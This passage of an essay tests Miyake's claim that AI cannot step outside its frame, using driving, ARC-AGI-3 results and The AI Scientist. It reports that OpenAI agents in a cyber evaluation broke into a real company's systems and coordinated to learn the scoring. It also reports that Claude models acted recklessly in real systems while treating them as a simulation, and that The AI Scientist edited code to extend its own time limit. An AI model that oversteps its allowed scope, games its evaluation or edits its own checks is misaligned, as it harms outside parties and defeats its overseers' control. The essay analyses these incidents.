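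Driving is therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot cope with open problems, but much weaker evidence on whether AI can change its own frame. The passenger chose the destination, and after the failure the state and the company, not the cars, decided where the cars could drive and whether they were ready for freeways.

### Unfamiliar games

Miyake also claims that AI cannot solve even problems similar to those it already has. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this by putting a model into small interactive environments without instructions. The model has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the environments and that frontier models scored under 1 per cent. So there was good evidence for Miyake's claim two months before his talk.

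The claim about similar problems is now false. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, another of his posts that month, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

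Adapting the setup accounts for the gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores, so people's preparations can still matter a lot. The models had to discover the goal of each game, which is much more than DeepMind's Atari player had to do, but they were still finding a frame that the game's designer had made.

### Agents outside the test

Some of the hardest cases for Miyake come from cybersecurity tests that went wrong. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems during an evaluation. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that hundreds of agents had taken part, and that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

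*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during testing. Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

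The two companies' incidents bear on Miyake's claim in nearly opposite ways, although they look alike. The Claude models left the intended setting but kept working on the problem they had been given, treating the world as an exercise after it had stopped being one. A person who can change frames would have noticed and stopped. This is close to what Miyake says is wrong with AI, except that the frame no longer kept anyone else safe.

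OpenAI's agents went further. Nobody had asked them to find out how the test worked or included the company's systems among the things they could act on, so they had got outside two parts of their frame, the situation and the possible actions. Miyake writes that "almost" no AI can get outside its frame, so a few exceptions do not contradict him. But he presents flexibility about frames as a human strength, and the agents' flexibility was a failure of control.

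### Who sets the problem

A defender of Miyake can reply that people still set the goals and the scores. People chose the car's destination and what counted as winning each game, and OpenAI's agents focused on the scoring only because someone had decided to score them.

This is true, but defending the claim this way makes it much broader. If an AI stays inside its frame as long as its goals came from somewhere else, most people at work are inside one too. A nurse's duties come from her hospital, and her hunger and fear of heights come from evolution. Miyake's contrast between people and AI would then disappear. To keep it, he needs a narrower claim, that people set their own problems while pursuing goals they may not have chosen. Agents now do a good deal of this. On a day-long software task, an agent has to decide what is wrong, which fault to look at first and when the work is good enough.

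There is also more direct evidence, some of it older than Miyake's May slides, that "AI never produces problems of its own" is too strong a description of some systems. *The AI Scientist* (Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and colleagues, 2024) described a system that proposed its own research ideas in machine learning, tested them and wrote papers. People supplied the field and some starting code. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A 2025 version worked without starting code, and one of the three papers submitted from it scored well enough in peer review for acceptance at a workshop, whose theme people had chosen.

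The remaining claim is about motivation. *The AI Scientist* looked for research questions because its makers had built it to, and being stopped would not have mattered to it. A human researcher, by contrast, may keep working on a question after the grant has run out and everyone has advised against it. Froese and Ziemke would say that only something that can die can care in this way. Miyake's question about how to give AI desires concerns this difference, and in 2019 he had no answer.

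His slides from May 2026 suggest he expects the gap to narrow. He imagines agents that trade knowledge with each other, and a "mother AI" that creates them and takes back their knowledge when it ends them. He also imagines AIs building their own culture, and calls an AI that compiles it and carries it forward a "scientist, artist". A scientist probably could not do this work without posing problems.

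The theme of many minds came up again in the autumn. Killscreen's *Yuko Hasegawa pairs Yuk Hui with a game AI architect* (2026) announced a conversation in Tokyo on 5 November between Miyake and Hui, a philosopher of technology. The organisers asked whether people should understand AI as "generated through the interaction of multiple intelligences". Miyake's statements about frames all concern a single AI and the problem that somebody gave it. Each agent in OpenAI's evaluation had such a problem, but the agents also exchanged messages, and nobody had set a problem for the group.
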